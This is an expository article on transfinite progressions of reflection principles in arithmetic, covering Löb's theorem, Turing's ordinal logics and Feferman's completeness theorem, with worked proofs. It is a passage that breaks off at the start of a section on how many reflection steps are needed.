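# Transfinite progressions of reflection principles as a model of extending self-trust

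## Formal theories, Löb's theorem and reflection principles

A transfinite progression of reflection principles is a family of mathematical theories in which each later theory adds a statement that the earlier ones are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. "Transfinite" means that the family continues past the finite stages to stages numbered by infinite ordinals. Alan Turing began studying such progressions in 1939, and Solomon Feferman developed the subject from 1962 to 1991. Both built on Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. Yet someone who uses such a theory in earnest seems to assume that it is sound, and can add that assumption as a new axiom. The resulting theory is stronger, but Gödel's result applies to it too.

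Feferman described the stronger theories as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Halbach quotes this remark in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026) and ends up doubting it, and philosophers still disagree about it. The same hierarchy of theories appears in work on artificial agents that act on proofs. There it seems to run downwards, because each agent can approve only successors that rely on a weaker theory than its own.

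### Theories and provability predicates

Here, a theory is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with the rules of logic. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation x + 1, addition and multiplication, plus the induction scheme: for every formula φ(x), if φ(0) holds and φ(x) always implies φ(x + 1), then φ holds of every number. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can tell whether any given formula is one of them.

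Logicians sort the sentences of arithmetic by their quantifiers. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a finite calculation settles ψ for any given x. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is an example. If a Π₁ sentence is false, a search will eventually find a counterexample. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", as in "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2". No finite calculation refutes such a sentence, since a search that has found no y so far may still find one later. The negation of a Π₁ sentence is a Σ₁ sentence, "there is an x such that ψ(x)". Even very weak theories prove every true Σ₁ sentence, because the calculation that checks an example can be written out as a proof.

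Arithmetic is about numbers, so Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof to express claims about proofs in it. A mechanical check can then decide whether x codes a proof in T of the formula coded by y, and an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses this relation. T proves every true instance of Prf(x, y) and refutes every false one. The provability predicate of T is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For a sentence A, □A denotes the Σ₁ sentence expressing that A has a proof in T.

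Martin Löb isolated in 1955 the three properties of □ that most arguments about it need:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, explains why PA satisfies D1 and D2. For D1, if PA proves A, then some number n codes the proof. PA proves that n codes a proof of A, and so it proves □A. For D2, joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA proves that this always works. D3 is D1 formalized in T, and it is harder to prove.

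The consistency statement Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). J. Barkley Rosser constructed a variant of the provability predicate that counts a proof of A only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-A. For a consistent theory, the variant picks out the same theorems, but T can prove the "consistency" statement built from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. So the second incompleteness theorem depends on how T's proofs are described as well as on which sentences have proofs. Turing's ordinal logics make use of a similar dependence on how axioms are described.

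Consistency is also much weaker than soundness. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the theory proves that PA is inconsistent, which is false.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem determines which soundness claims about itself a theory T can prove. If T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves every implication with A as its conclusion. The theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and it implies that all such sentences are provable.

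The proof uses D1 to D3 and Gödel's diagonal lemma: for every formula C(x) of arithmetic, there is a sentence B that T proves equivalent to C applied to B's code number. It follows the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with the steps filled in. Assume that T proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. By D1, applied to one half of line 1, T proves □(B → (□B → A)).
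3. By D2, T proves □B → □(□B → A).
4. By D2 again, T proves □B → (□□B → □A).
5. By D3, T proves □B → □□B.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give □B → □A.
7. The assumption □A → A turns line 6 into □B → A.
8. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves B.
9. By D1, T proves □B.
10. Lines 7 and 9 give A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. Con(T) is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proves Con(T), T also proves 0 = 1.

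Choosing a provability predicate for which D2 or D3 fails does not help much, because Halbach gives a shorter argument that uses only D1. Let γ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬□γ. If T also proved □γ → γ, it would prove that □γ implies both γ and ¬γ. T would then prove ¬□γ, hence γ, and by D1 also □γ, so T would be inconsistent. This result is weaker than Löb's theorem, which rules out every non-trivial instance of soundness rather than just one, but it still shows that no consistent theory proves all instances of its own soundness.

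Someone who reasons strictly within T can accept the conclusion of any particular proof in T, because for each number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n does code such a proof, T proves A outright, and if it does not, T refutes the "if" clause. Logicians call a version of this fact small reflection, and *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) lists it among the basic tools. But suppose the reasoner learns, from a source beyond doubt, that a proof of A exists, and nobody has produced the proof. To conclude A, she needs □A → A, which T proves only when it proves A anyway.

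Non-standard models make the difference between "each" and "all" easier to see. These structures satisfy T's axioms but contain infinite "numbers" beyond the ordinary 0, 1, 2, and so on. In such a structure □A can hold because one of these infinite elements passes the test for coding a proof, even though no real proof exists. Checking ordinary cases does not rule this out, however many are checked and even if a uniform method produces the checks. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) studies procedures that supply a separate proof for each local consistency claim, and finds that they do not quite yield a uniform soundness principle.

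### Four statements of soundness

If T cannot prove its own soundness, we can add a statement of its soundness as a new axiom. Logicians use four such statements, which differ in strength. In the table, φ(ẋ) is the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into φ, so □φ(ẋ) means "T proves φ of this particular number".

| Statement | Form | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Con(T) | ¬□(0 = 1) | a single sentence |
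| Local reflection, Rfn(T) | □φ → φ | one axiom for each sentence φ |
| Uniform reflection, RFN(T) | for every x, □φ(ẋ) → φ(x) | one axiom for each formula φ(x) |
| Global reflection | for every sentence x, if T proves x, then x is true | a single sentence in a larger language |

Con(T) is the weakest of these principles, but it guarantees that all of T's Π₁ theorems are true. If T proved a false Π₁ sentence, the negation would be a true Σ₁ sentence, which T would also prove, so T would be inconsistent. Very weak theories can carry out this argument, so *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) treats Con(T) as equivalent to reflection for purely universal sentences.

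The guarantee does not extend to Σ₁ sentences. Rfn(T) implies Con(T), as the case where φ is 0 = 1 shows, but the converse fails for a sound T. For the Σ₁ sentence ¬Con(T), the instance of local reflection is "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". If T + Con(T) proved this instance, it would also prove that T does not prove ¬Con(T). This is equivalent to the consistency of T + Con(T), which T + Con(T) cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

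RFN(T) contains Rfn(T), since a sentence is a formula with no free variable, but it is more general. Over PA it is equivalent to the scheme "if T proves φ(n) for every number n, then φ holds of every number". The ω-rule is the corresponding infinite inference, from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on to "for every x, φ(x)", and RFN(T) is a finite stand-in for it. Halbach remarks, with some merit, that RFN(T) is for this reason not obviously a statement of soundness. Anyone who holds that all theorems of T are true, and that T proves every φ(n), should certainly agree that φ holds of every number. But this agreement relies on a single thought about all the theorems together, whereas Rfn(T) has only a separate axiom for each sentence.

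Global reflection expresses that single thought, and it is the only one of the four that may be impossible to state in T's own language, because of Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Suppose some formula True(x) of arithmetic satisfied True(A) ↔ A for every arithmetical sentence A. The diagonal lemma would yield a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(L), and L would then be equivalent to its own negation. For an arithmetical theory such as PA, one must therefore add a truth predicate as a new symbol, with axioms governing it. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, who introduced the local and global labels in 1968, treated the schemes as what can still be stated when no truth predicate is available.

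The strength of global reflection depends on the axioms for truth. By Halbach's rule of thumb, if the axioms only link each sentence A of the old language to the claim that A is true, global reflection gives no more than Rfn(T) or RFN(T). It gives more if the axioms also relate the truth of sentences built with "and", "not" and "every" to the truth of simpler sentences, as in Feferman's reflective closure. With suitable axioms of this kind for PA, global reflection is provable.

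Ordinary induction illustrates the additional power of the uniform scheme. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is weaker than PA and allows induction only for formulas without unbounded quantifiers. Let φ(x) be any formula, and let C be the assumption that φ(0) holds and that φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x. For each n, PRA proves C → φ(n) by applying the implication n times. PRA can also prove that such a proof exists for every n. RFN(PRA) then gives "for every n, C → φ(n)", which is induction for φ. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) opens its account of reflection and arithmetic with Kreisel and Lévy's result that PRA with uniform reflection is exactly PA.

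### Ordinals up to ε₀

Doing the same one level up, with PA as the starting theory, requires ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2, and later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The limit of these towers is ε₀, the smallest ordinal β for which ω^β = β. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a unique finite expression, called its Cantor normal form, built from ω, addition, powers and ordinary numbers. One example is ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + 5. A computer can compare two such expressions, so PA can define the ordering by coding the expressions as numbers.

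The ordering is well-founded, which means that no sequence of ordinals descends forever. For instance, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, and however large that number is, only finitely many steps can follow. Well-foundedness justifies transfinite induction: if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal in the range.

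Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that PA proves transfinite induction up to any given ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. The limit comes from his consistency proof for PA. As Rathjen (2014) explains in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and described a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction would therefore start an endless descent, so if there is no such descent, PA is consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, and since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot prove that there is no such descent. Logicians call ε₀ the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA, meaning the smallest ordinal up to which the theory cannot prove transfinite induction when ordinals are written in a natural notation.

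### Goodstein sequences

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about whole numbers that illustrates the gap between "each" and "all". It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents, also written that way. The second term is found by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the third by replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and has about 7 × 10^121,210,694 terms before it ends. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0.

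His proof replaces the base at each step with ω. The sequence from 3 becomes ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both the old base and the new one, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore decrease even when the numbers grow. Since the ordinals all lie below ε₀ and cannot decrease forever, the sequence must end.

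Let G(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0". Each G(n) is a true Σ₁ sentence, so PA proves it. In principle, one could write out the sequence. The general theorem, "for every n, G(n)", is a Π₂ sentence, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it.

PA does, however, prove that every G(n) is provable in PA. The argument uses Gentzen's work rather than computing the sequences, since PA would first have to prove that they all end. The ordinals in the sequence from n lie below some finite tower of ω's whose height depends on n, and PA proves transfinite induction up to each tower. A mechanical recipe turns the proof for one tower into a proof for the next. PA proves that this recipe works at every height, and so it proves "for every n, □G(n)". PA cannot combine these proofs into a single proof of "for every n, G(n)", because each higher tower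 requires induction on a more complicated formula.

Uniform reflection closes the gap. The axiom of RFN(PA) for the formula G is "for every n, □G(n) → G(n)". Together with "for every n, □G(n)", it implies "for every n, G(n)".

Local reflection, unlike uniform reflection, would not have been enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that each axiom □φ → φ of Rfn(PA) follows from PA together with true Π₁ sentences. If PA proves φ, the axiom follows from φ. If not, "PA does not prove φ" is a true Π₁ sentence, and the axiom follows from that. Now suppose that PA plus some true Π₁ sentence, "for every y, θ(y)", proved Goodstein's theorem. PA alone would then prove that, for every n, a search through 0, 1, 2, … finds either the step at which the sequence from n reaches 0 or a counterexample to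 θ. Since θ has no counterexamples, this search computes how long the sequence takes to reach 0. But E. A. Cichon showed in 1983 that these lengths grow faster than any function that PA can prove is defined everywhere.

With RFN(PA), the same reasoning that proves Goodstein's theorem also proves transfinite induction up to ε₀, which gives Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. The proof-theoretic ordinal of PA + RFN(PA) is larger than ε₀. It is ε₁, the next solution of ω^β = β. A computer can still list the axioms of PA + RFN(PA), so Löb's theorem applies to this theory too, and it cannot prove its own uniform reflection scheme.

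## Turing's ordinal logics

We can add the uniform reflection scheme of PA + RFN(PA) to that theory, and then repeat the step. Turing studied how far such repetition leads in his Princeton doctoral thesis, written under Alonzo Church and published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. No single theory proves every truth of arithmetic, but perhaps every truth has a proof somewhere in a growing family of theories. Turing called a uniform method for attaching a formal system to each named ordinal an "ordinal logic". Logicians now usually call the resulting family of theories a progression.

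### Building a progression

A progression has a starting theory and two rules for going on:

- T₀ is the starting theory, such as PA.
- T_(α+1) is T_α together with a statement that T_α is consistent or sound.
- If λ is a limit ordinal, meaning one like ω that has no immediate predecessor, T_λ is the union of all the earlier theories.

If the added statement is Con, then T₁ is PA + Con(PA), T₂ is T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. T_ω contains all these theories, and T_(ω+1) is T_ω + Con(T_ω).

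Turing himself started from a version of the system of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and at successor steps he added local reflection, at least for Π₂ sentences, instead of Con. He proved that if one system has only true Π₂ theorems, so does the next. The extensions therefore inherit this soundness from the starting theory, but the proof doesn't show that the starting theory has it. Turing thought it would be "most unsound" to use this particular ordinal logic as a foundation, since nobody could be certain that the theorems of *Principia* were true.

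The three clauses do not determine what T_(ω+1) is, as *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) points out, because they do not specify how to write the sentence Con(T_ω) in arithmetic. To write it, we need a formula that picks out the axioms of T_ω. At finite stages this is easy, because we can turn a formula for the axioms of one theory into a formula for those of the next. At ω there is no immediately preceding theory to modify, so we need a program that lists all the earlier theories, and many different programs do this. PA may be unable to prove that two such programs list the same theories, and then the two versions of Con(T_ω) can differ in what they imply.

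### Kleene's O

The index of a stage must therefore carry a program with it, which an ordinal does not. Turing used expressions of Church's lambda calculus as indices, and later authors mostly use an equivalent system, Kleene's O, whose members are ordinary numbers. Write e(n) for the output of program number e on input n. The definition has three rules, which *Truth and Turing* gives in nearly this form:

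- 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then 2^a, written suc(a), is a notation for α + 1.
- If e(0), e(1), e(2), … are all notations, each lying below the next, then 3·5^e, written lim(e), is a notation for the limit of their ordinals.

Here a lies below suc(a), each e(n) lies below lim(e), and whatever lies below a notation also lies below everything above it.

The finite ordinals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have only the notations 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16, respectively, but ω has infinitely many. One program lists the notations for all finite ordinals, another lists every second one, and a third does unnecessary arithmetic before each output. Each program has its own number e, so each yields a different notation lim(e) for ω.

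A single formula of arithmetic can now describe the axioms of every stage. It defines x to be an axiom of T_a if one of three conditions holds: x is an axiom of T₀; a is suc(b) and x is either an axiom of T_b or the sentence Con(T_b); or a is lim(e) and x is an axiom of T_e(n) for some n. The formula refers to consistency statements that contain the formula itself, but the diagonal lemma permits this self-reference.

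The formula applies to every number a, including numbers that are not notations. Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, lets a program use its own number in its calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program e whose first output, e(0), is suc(lim(e)). Then lim(e) is not a notation, since it would have to lie above its own successor, but the formula still assigns it a theory, T_lim(e). This theory contains T_suc(lim(e)), which has Con(T_lim(e)) as an axiom. T_lim(e) therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

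Genuine notations do not cause such accidents. If the axioms of T₀ are true, transfinite induction shows that T_a is true for every a in O. But no algorithm can tell genuine notations from spurious ones. Turing proved this by contradiction. If there were such an algorithm, a program could list every notation for an ordinal and combine them into a notation for a larger ordinal, which would have to be on the list already. Logicians later showed that no formula of arithmetic defines O either, so membership in O is harder to settle than the truth of arithmetical sentences of any fixed complexity.

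### The completeness theorem

In modern terms, Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T_a proves the sentence. An algorithm computes a from the sentence.

Turing's own example was Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y, z and n with n > 2 satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. In 1939 nobody knew whether this was true, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. We can code each quadruple (x, y, z, n) as a single number k and write the theorem as a Π₁ sentence F, "for every k, k does not code a counterexample". The proof then runs as follows, with PA as T₀ and Con as the added statement.

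1. Write a program e that, on input n, checks whether any of the numbers 0, 1, …, n codes a counterexample to F. If none does, the program outputs the notation for the finite ordinal n. If one does, it outputs suc(lim(e)).
2. Suppose that F is false and that m codes a counterexample. From input m onwards, the program outputs suc(lim(e)). Since T_lim(e) is the union of the theories on the program's list, it contains T_suc(lim(e)).
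3. One axiom of T_suc(lim(e)) is Con(T_lim(e)). So T_lim(e) proves its own consistency and is inconsistent.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only elementary facts about programs and proofs, and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves that if F is false, T_lim(e) is inconsistent. Equivalently, PA proves Con(T_lim(e)) → F.
5. T_suc(lim(e)) contains PA and the axiom Con(T_lim(e)), so it proves F.

The program switches to the broken notation from the earlier example only if F has a counterexample. The five steps do not assume that F is true. Its truth matters only to whether suc(lim(e)) is a genuine notation. Because F is true, it has no counterexample, so the program lists the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suc(lim(e)) is a genuine notation for ω + 1.

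The same recipe also works on a false sentence, such as the claim that x² + y² = z² has no solution in positive whole numbers. It produces a number a for which T_a proves this claim, even though 3² + 4² = 5². But here a isn't a notation. Welch notes in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* that in such cases the theory is inconsistent and so proves everything.

### Why the theorem yields no knowledge

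Someone who wants to learn from T_suc(lim(e)) whether Fermat's last theorem is true needs a reason to trust that theory. The obvious reason would be that suc(lim(e)) is a notation for an ordinal, because the stages at genuine notations are sound. But suc(lim(e)) is a notation exactly when Fermat's last theorem is true, so she would have to settle the theorem first. "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value", Turing wrote, because anyone who accepted the notation would already be assuming Fermat's last theorem.

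The words "as usual" refer to another ordinal logic in the same paper, which Turing had designed to be trivially complete. For each Π₂ sentence A, he constructed an expression that names the ordinal ω if A is true and names no ordinal if A is false. The logic accepts A when given that expression. It adds no consistency statements and involves almost no reasoning, yet every true Π₂ sentence has an ordinal that "proves" it. Turing remarked that he had wanted large ordinals with simple descriptions but got "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way".

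This was a setback for Turing's project. He had hoped that a complete ordinal logic would confine all the non-mechanical steps in a proof to one kind of judgement, that a given expression names an ordinal. His theorem achieves this for Π₁ sentences, but only by moving the whole difficulty into that judgement. Feferman later wrote that recognizing such expressions requires somewhat more intuition than Turing suggested (quoted by Appel in *The Birth of Computer Science at Princeton in the 1930s*), which seems an understatement for the rigged notations.

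The logician Torkel Franzén argued that the infinitely many consistency axioms in T_lim(e) contribute nothing, in a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *Re: Progressions of theories* (2003). He held that the construction goes up to ω + 1 only because a limit stage is the first place that allows a non-standard description of a theory's axioms. Zach (2003) disagreed in a reply on the same list. He found the formula for the axioms perfectly natural and thought the trick was in the notations. He also thought that the consistency axioms play a role, since F is roughly equivalent to the consistency of the theory that contains them all.

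Zach is right about where the program is rigged, but Franzén's argument about the axioms is stronger. Let T_ω be the union of the finite stages as an unrigged program lists them. PA proves that Con(T_lim(e)) is equivalent to the conjunction of F and Con(T_ω). If F holds, the rigged and unrigged programs have the same outputs, and if F fails, T_lim(e) is inconsistent. The infinitely many consistency axioms matter only to Con(T_ω), and the proof of F uses the other conjunct.

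We can get the same effect without any infinite stage by rigging the description of PA itself. Let PA′ be the theory whose axioms are given by this rule:

- x is an axiom of PA′ if x is an axiom of PA, or if there is a counterexample to F and x is the sentence 0 = 1.

A computer can list these axioms by listing those of PA while it searches for a counterexample. Since F is true, the search never succeeds, and PA′ has the same axioms as PA. But Con(PA′) implies F, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. So a single step, from PA to PA + Con(PA′), is enough to prove Fermat's last theorem, and the proof doesn't need Gödel's theorem. PA also proves that Con(PA′) is equivalent to Con(PA) and F together, so adding Con(PA′) as an axiom amounts to adding both.

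A progression along O rules out this shortcut, since it fixes the description of the starting axioms and each finite ordinal has only one notation. The first ordinal whose notation can be rigged is ω. This protection depends on the choice of O. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) also considers progressions of uniform reflection indexed by arbitrary computable orderings. In these progressions, every true Π₁ sentence has a proof along some ordering with just one element, because a program can describe an ordering that has one element if the sentence is true and many more if it is false.

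### Different theories at the same ordinal

Since every true Π₁ sentence is provable at some notation for ω + 1, the theorems must depend on which notation is used. Suppose a is a notation for ω + 1. T_a is consistent, so Con(T_a) is a true Π₁ sentence, and T_a does not prove it. But by Turing's theorem, T_b proves Con(T_a) for some other notation b for ω + 1. Two theories can therefore have notations for the same ordinal even though one proves the consistency of the other.

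There is no such variation below ω + 1. All notations for ω give the same T_ω, because the union of the finite stages is the same whatever program lists them. Differences begin when an axiom refers to the program. Turing also proved a more general result, which Feferman (1998) summarizes in *Ordinal logics*: an ordinal logic that always gets stronger as the ordinals increase cannot give the same theorems for every notation for the same ordinal.

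This also undid Turing's hope of ranking theorems by "depth", meaning how large an ordinal their proofs require. With all of O available, every true Π₁ sentence has a proof by ω + 1, so the ranking hardly distinguishes between them. The idea works better within a single well-behaved system of notations, such as the Cantor normal forms below ε₀, where Pakhomov and colleagues note that the number of reflection steps needed to reach a theory reflects its strength. But Walsh stresses that nobody has a precise definition of which notation systems count as natural, so there is no general way to exclude the rigged ones while keeping the rest.

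### The limit of local reflection

Π₁ sentences were less than Turing wanted. His main interest was in what he called number-theoretic theorems, which state that some simple calculable function takes the value 0 infinitely often. These are equivalent to Π₂ sentences. He thought them especially important because they include every claim that a new rule of inference leads only to formulas that were already provable. He also showed how to put the Riemann hypothesis in this form. He expected his ordinal logic to prove every true sentence of this kind, but admitted that he had no proof. (Pakhomov and colleagues describe the conjecture as covering all arithmetical truths, which goes further than Turing's own text.)

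Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's expectation was wrong. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia extends an argument that we have already met for the single theory Rfn(PA). Let T* be T₀ together with all true Π₁ sentences. No computer can list the axioms of T*, so it isn't a theory in the sense used here, but it serves as a ceiling. In a progression based on local reflection, every theorem of every T_a, for a in O, is also a theorem of T*. The proof is by transfinite induction:

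- T* contains T₀ by definition.
- Suppose that T* proves everything that T_b proves, and consider a new axiom of T_suc(b), "if T_b proves φ, then φ". As with Rfn(PA), it follows either from φ, which T* proves if T_b does, or from the true Π₁ sentence "T_b does not prove φ".
- Each axiom of a limit stage T_lim(e) already belongs to some earlier stage T_e(n), so T* proves it.

When T₀ is PA, the theories in the progression together prove exactly the theorems of T*. A proof in T* uses only finitely many true Π₁ sentences, which we can join into one, and by Turing's theorem that sentence is provable at some notation for ω + 1. The stages at ω + 1 therefore together prove everything that any later stage proves. Going further makes individual theories stronger but adds no theorems to the total. The total is also the same if we add only Con at each step instead of local reflection.

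Goodstein's theorem is a true Π₂ sentence that does not follow from PA together with true Π₁ sentences. So no progression that starts from PA and adds local reflection proves it, however far the progression goes and whichever notations it uses. But a single step of uniform reflection from PA is enough to prove it.

For any other sound starting theory, a version of Gödel's argument produces a sentence that the progression does not prove. A sentence is a theorem of T* if it has a proof from the axioms of T₀ and a finite list of true Π₁ sentences. This condition has the form "there is an x such that for every y", so its negation is Π₂. By the diagonal lemma, there is a Π₂ sentence L equivalent to "L is not a theorem of T*". If T* proved L, then L would be true, because T* is sound, and so T* would not prove L, a contradiction. Therefore T* does not prove L, and L is true.

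Uniform reflection avoids this limit because a single axiom covers infinitely many cases. T* can prove each case separately by the argument above, but it may have no single proof that covers all of them, just as PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. In the same 1962 paper, Feferman proved that progressions based on uniform reflection prove every true sentence of arithmetic, including every true Π₂ sentence.

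## Feferman's completeness theorem

Feferman's completeness theorem, from *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (Feferman 1962), also limits how far these progressions have to go. If the progression starts from PA, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable in T_a for some notation a for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), which is smaller than ε₀. A computer can list the axioms of each T_a, so no T_a proves every true sentence, and no single notation works for all of them.

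### Uniform reflection as an ω-rule

The ω-rule infers "for every x, φ(x)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), …. PA with this rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic, but the proofs are infinite trees, with a branch for each number wherever the rule applies. Every true sentence still has a proof if we allow only trees that a program can generate. Logicians usually credit this result to Joseph Shoenfield, who published it in 1959, but Pakhomov and colleagues point out that Kurt Schütte had already proved it in 1956.

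Schütte's method uses a program that starts from a given sentence and works backwards through possible proofs, building a tree. For "for every x, φ(x)", the program opens a branch for each number. For "there is an x such that φ(x)", it can't pick the right number in advance, so it tries 0, then 1, then 2, and so on along the same branch. A branch ends when it reaches a true statement that a simple calculation can check. If the original sentence is true, every branch ends and the tree is a proof, but if it is false, some branch goes on forever. We can write the program without knowing whether the sentence is true.

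According to Frittaion's *Iterating Reflection over Intuitionistic Arithmetic* (2024), the "true core" of Feferman's theorem is that iterated uniform reflection proves everything PA proves with these computable trees. Suppose that T_b proves all the premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … of one application of the ω-rule. Because a single program produces all the branches, there is a finite proof of "for every n, T_b proves φ(n)". Uniform reflection for T_b then gives "for every x, φ(x)", so one more stage of the progression replaces one use of the ω-rule. Local reflection would give only the separate conclusions φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ….

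### A short proof

Feferman's proof is hard to follow because it applies Kleene's recursion theorem in increasingly entangled ways. Pakhomov and colleagues found a much shorter proof in three steps and note that none of the steps is new by itself.

Their proof uses computable orderings of numbers instead of notations in O. Given such an ordering L, let R_a be PA plus the uniform reflection scheme of R_b for every b below a in L, and let R(L) be PA plus the uniform reflection scheme of R_a for every a in L. For example, if L has one element, R(L) is PA + RFN(PA). PA must be able to prove that L is a linear ordering, but need not prove that L is well-founded.

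The first step turns the sentence φ we want to prove into the claim that some computable ordering is well-founded. Goodstein's theorem is an easy example. Let L consist of the pairs (n, k) such that the Goodstein sequence from n has a k-th term. Put (n, k) below (m, j) if n < m, or if n = m and k > j. The pairs for each n form a block in which later terms are lower. If every sequence ends, all the blocks are finite and L has order type ω. If the sequence from some n never ends, its block is an infinite descending chain. So L is well-founded if and only if Goodstein's theorem is true.

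For sentences with more quantifiers, the ordering comes from a tree. An example is the sentence "for every x there is a y such that for every z, ψ(x, y, z)", where a finite calculation decides whether ψ(x, y, z) holds. A counterexample consists of a number x and a function f such that ψ(x, y, f(y)) fails for every y. A program can list the finite beginnings x, f(0), f(1), …, f(k) of possible counterexamples by checking that ψ(x, y, f(y)) fails for every y up to k. These beginnings form a tree, and the sentence is true exactly if the tree has no infinite branch. The Kleene–Brouwer ordering is a linear ordering of the tree that places each sequence above all its extensions and otherwise compares two sequences at the first place where they differ. This ordering is well-founded exactly if the tree has no infinite branch.

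PA cannot quantify over functions like f, because they are infinite objects. The argument so far therefore takes place in ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers in which every arithmetical formula defines a set. ACA₀ proves that φ is equivalent to the well-foundedness of L.

The second step leads back to PA. That every non-empty set has a least element in L cannot be stated in the language of PA, but transfinite induction along L can be stated as a scheme, TI(L), with one axiom for each arithmetical formula. Any structure that satisfies PA + TI(L), even a non-standard one, can be enlarged by adding just those sets that arithmetical formulas define in it. The enlarged structure satisfies ACA₀, and L is well-founded in it because a non-empty set without a least element would violate the induction axiom for the formula that defines the set. So φ holds in every structure that satisfies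 PA + TI(L), and by Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, PA + TI(L) proves φ.

The remaining step is to prove TI(L) by iterated reflection. Let θ formalize the statement that whenever b lies below a in such an ordering, R_a proves induction along the part of the ordering below b.

1. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA proves θ.
2. By θ, applied to b instead of a, PA proves "for every c below b, R_b proves induction below c".
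3. R_a contains PA and the uniform reflection scheme of R_b. So R_a proves "for every c below b, induction holds below c".
4. This implies induction below b. If a property passes to each element from all the smaller ones, line 3 shows that it holds of everything below c, and hence of c itself, for any c below b.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that PA proves □θ → θ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves θ.

Adding one new element on top of L gives a longer ordering, L + 1. By the reasoning in lines 2 to 4, R(L + 1) proves induction along all of L, and therefore proves φ.

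The argument doesn't require L to be well-founded, because it uses Löb's theorem instead of induction along L. The construction also works for false sentences. If φ is false, L contains an infinite descent, but R(L + 1) still proves φ and is therefore unsound. This leads to the same circularity as in Turing's theorem, since we have reason to trust R(L + 1) only if we know that L is well-founded, and the well-foundedness of L is equivalent to φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds this circularity in Feferman's version.

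### How many steps are necessary

Pakhomov and colleagues also determined how long the orderings must be, which depends on the number of alternating quantifiers. A Π₃ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, …", a Π₄ sentence has one more quantifier, and so on. The negation of a Πₖ sentence is a Σₖ sentence.

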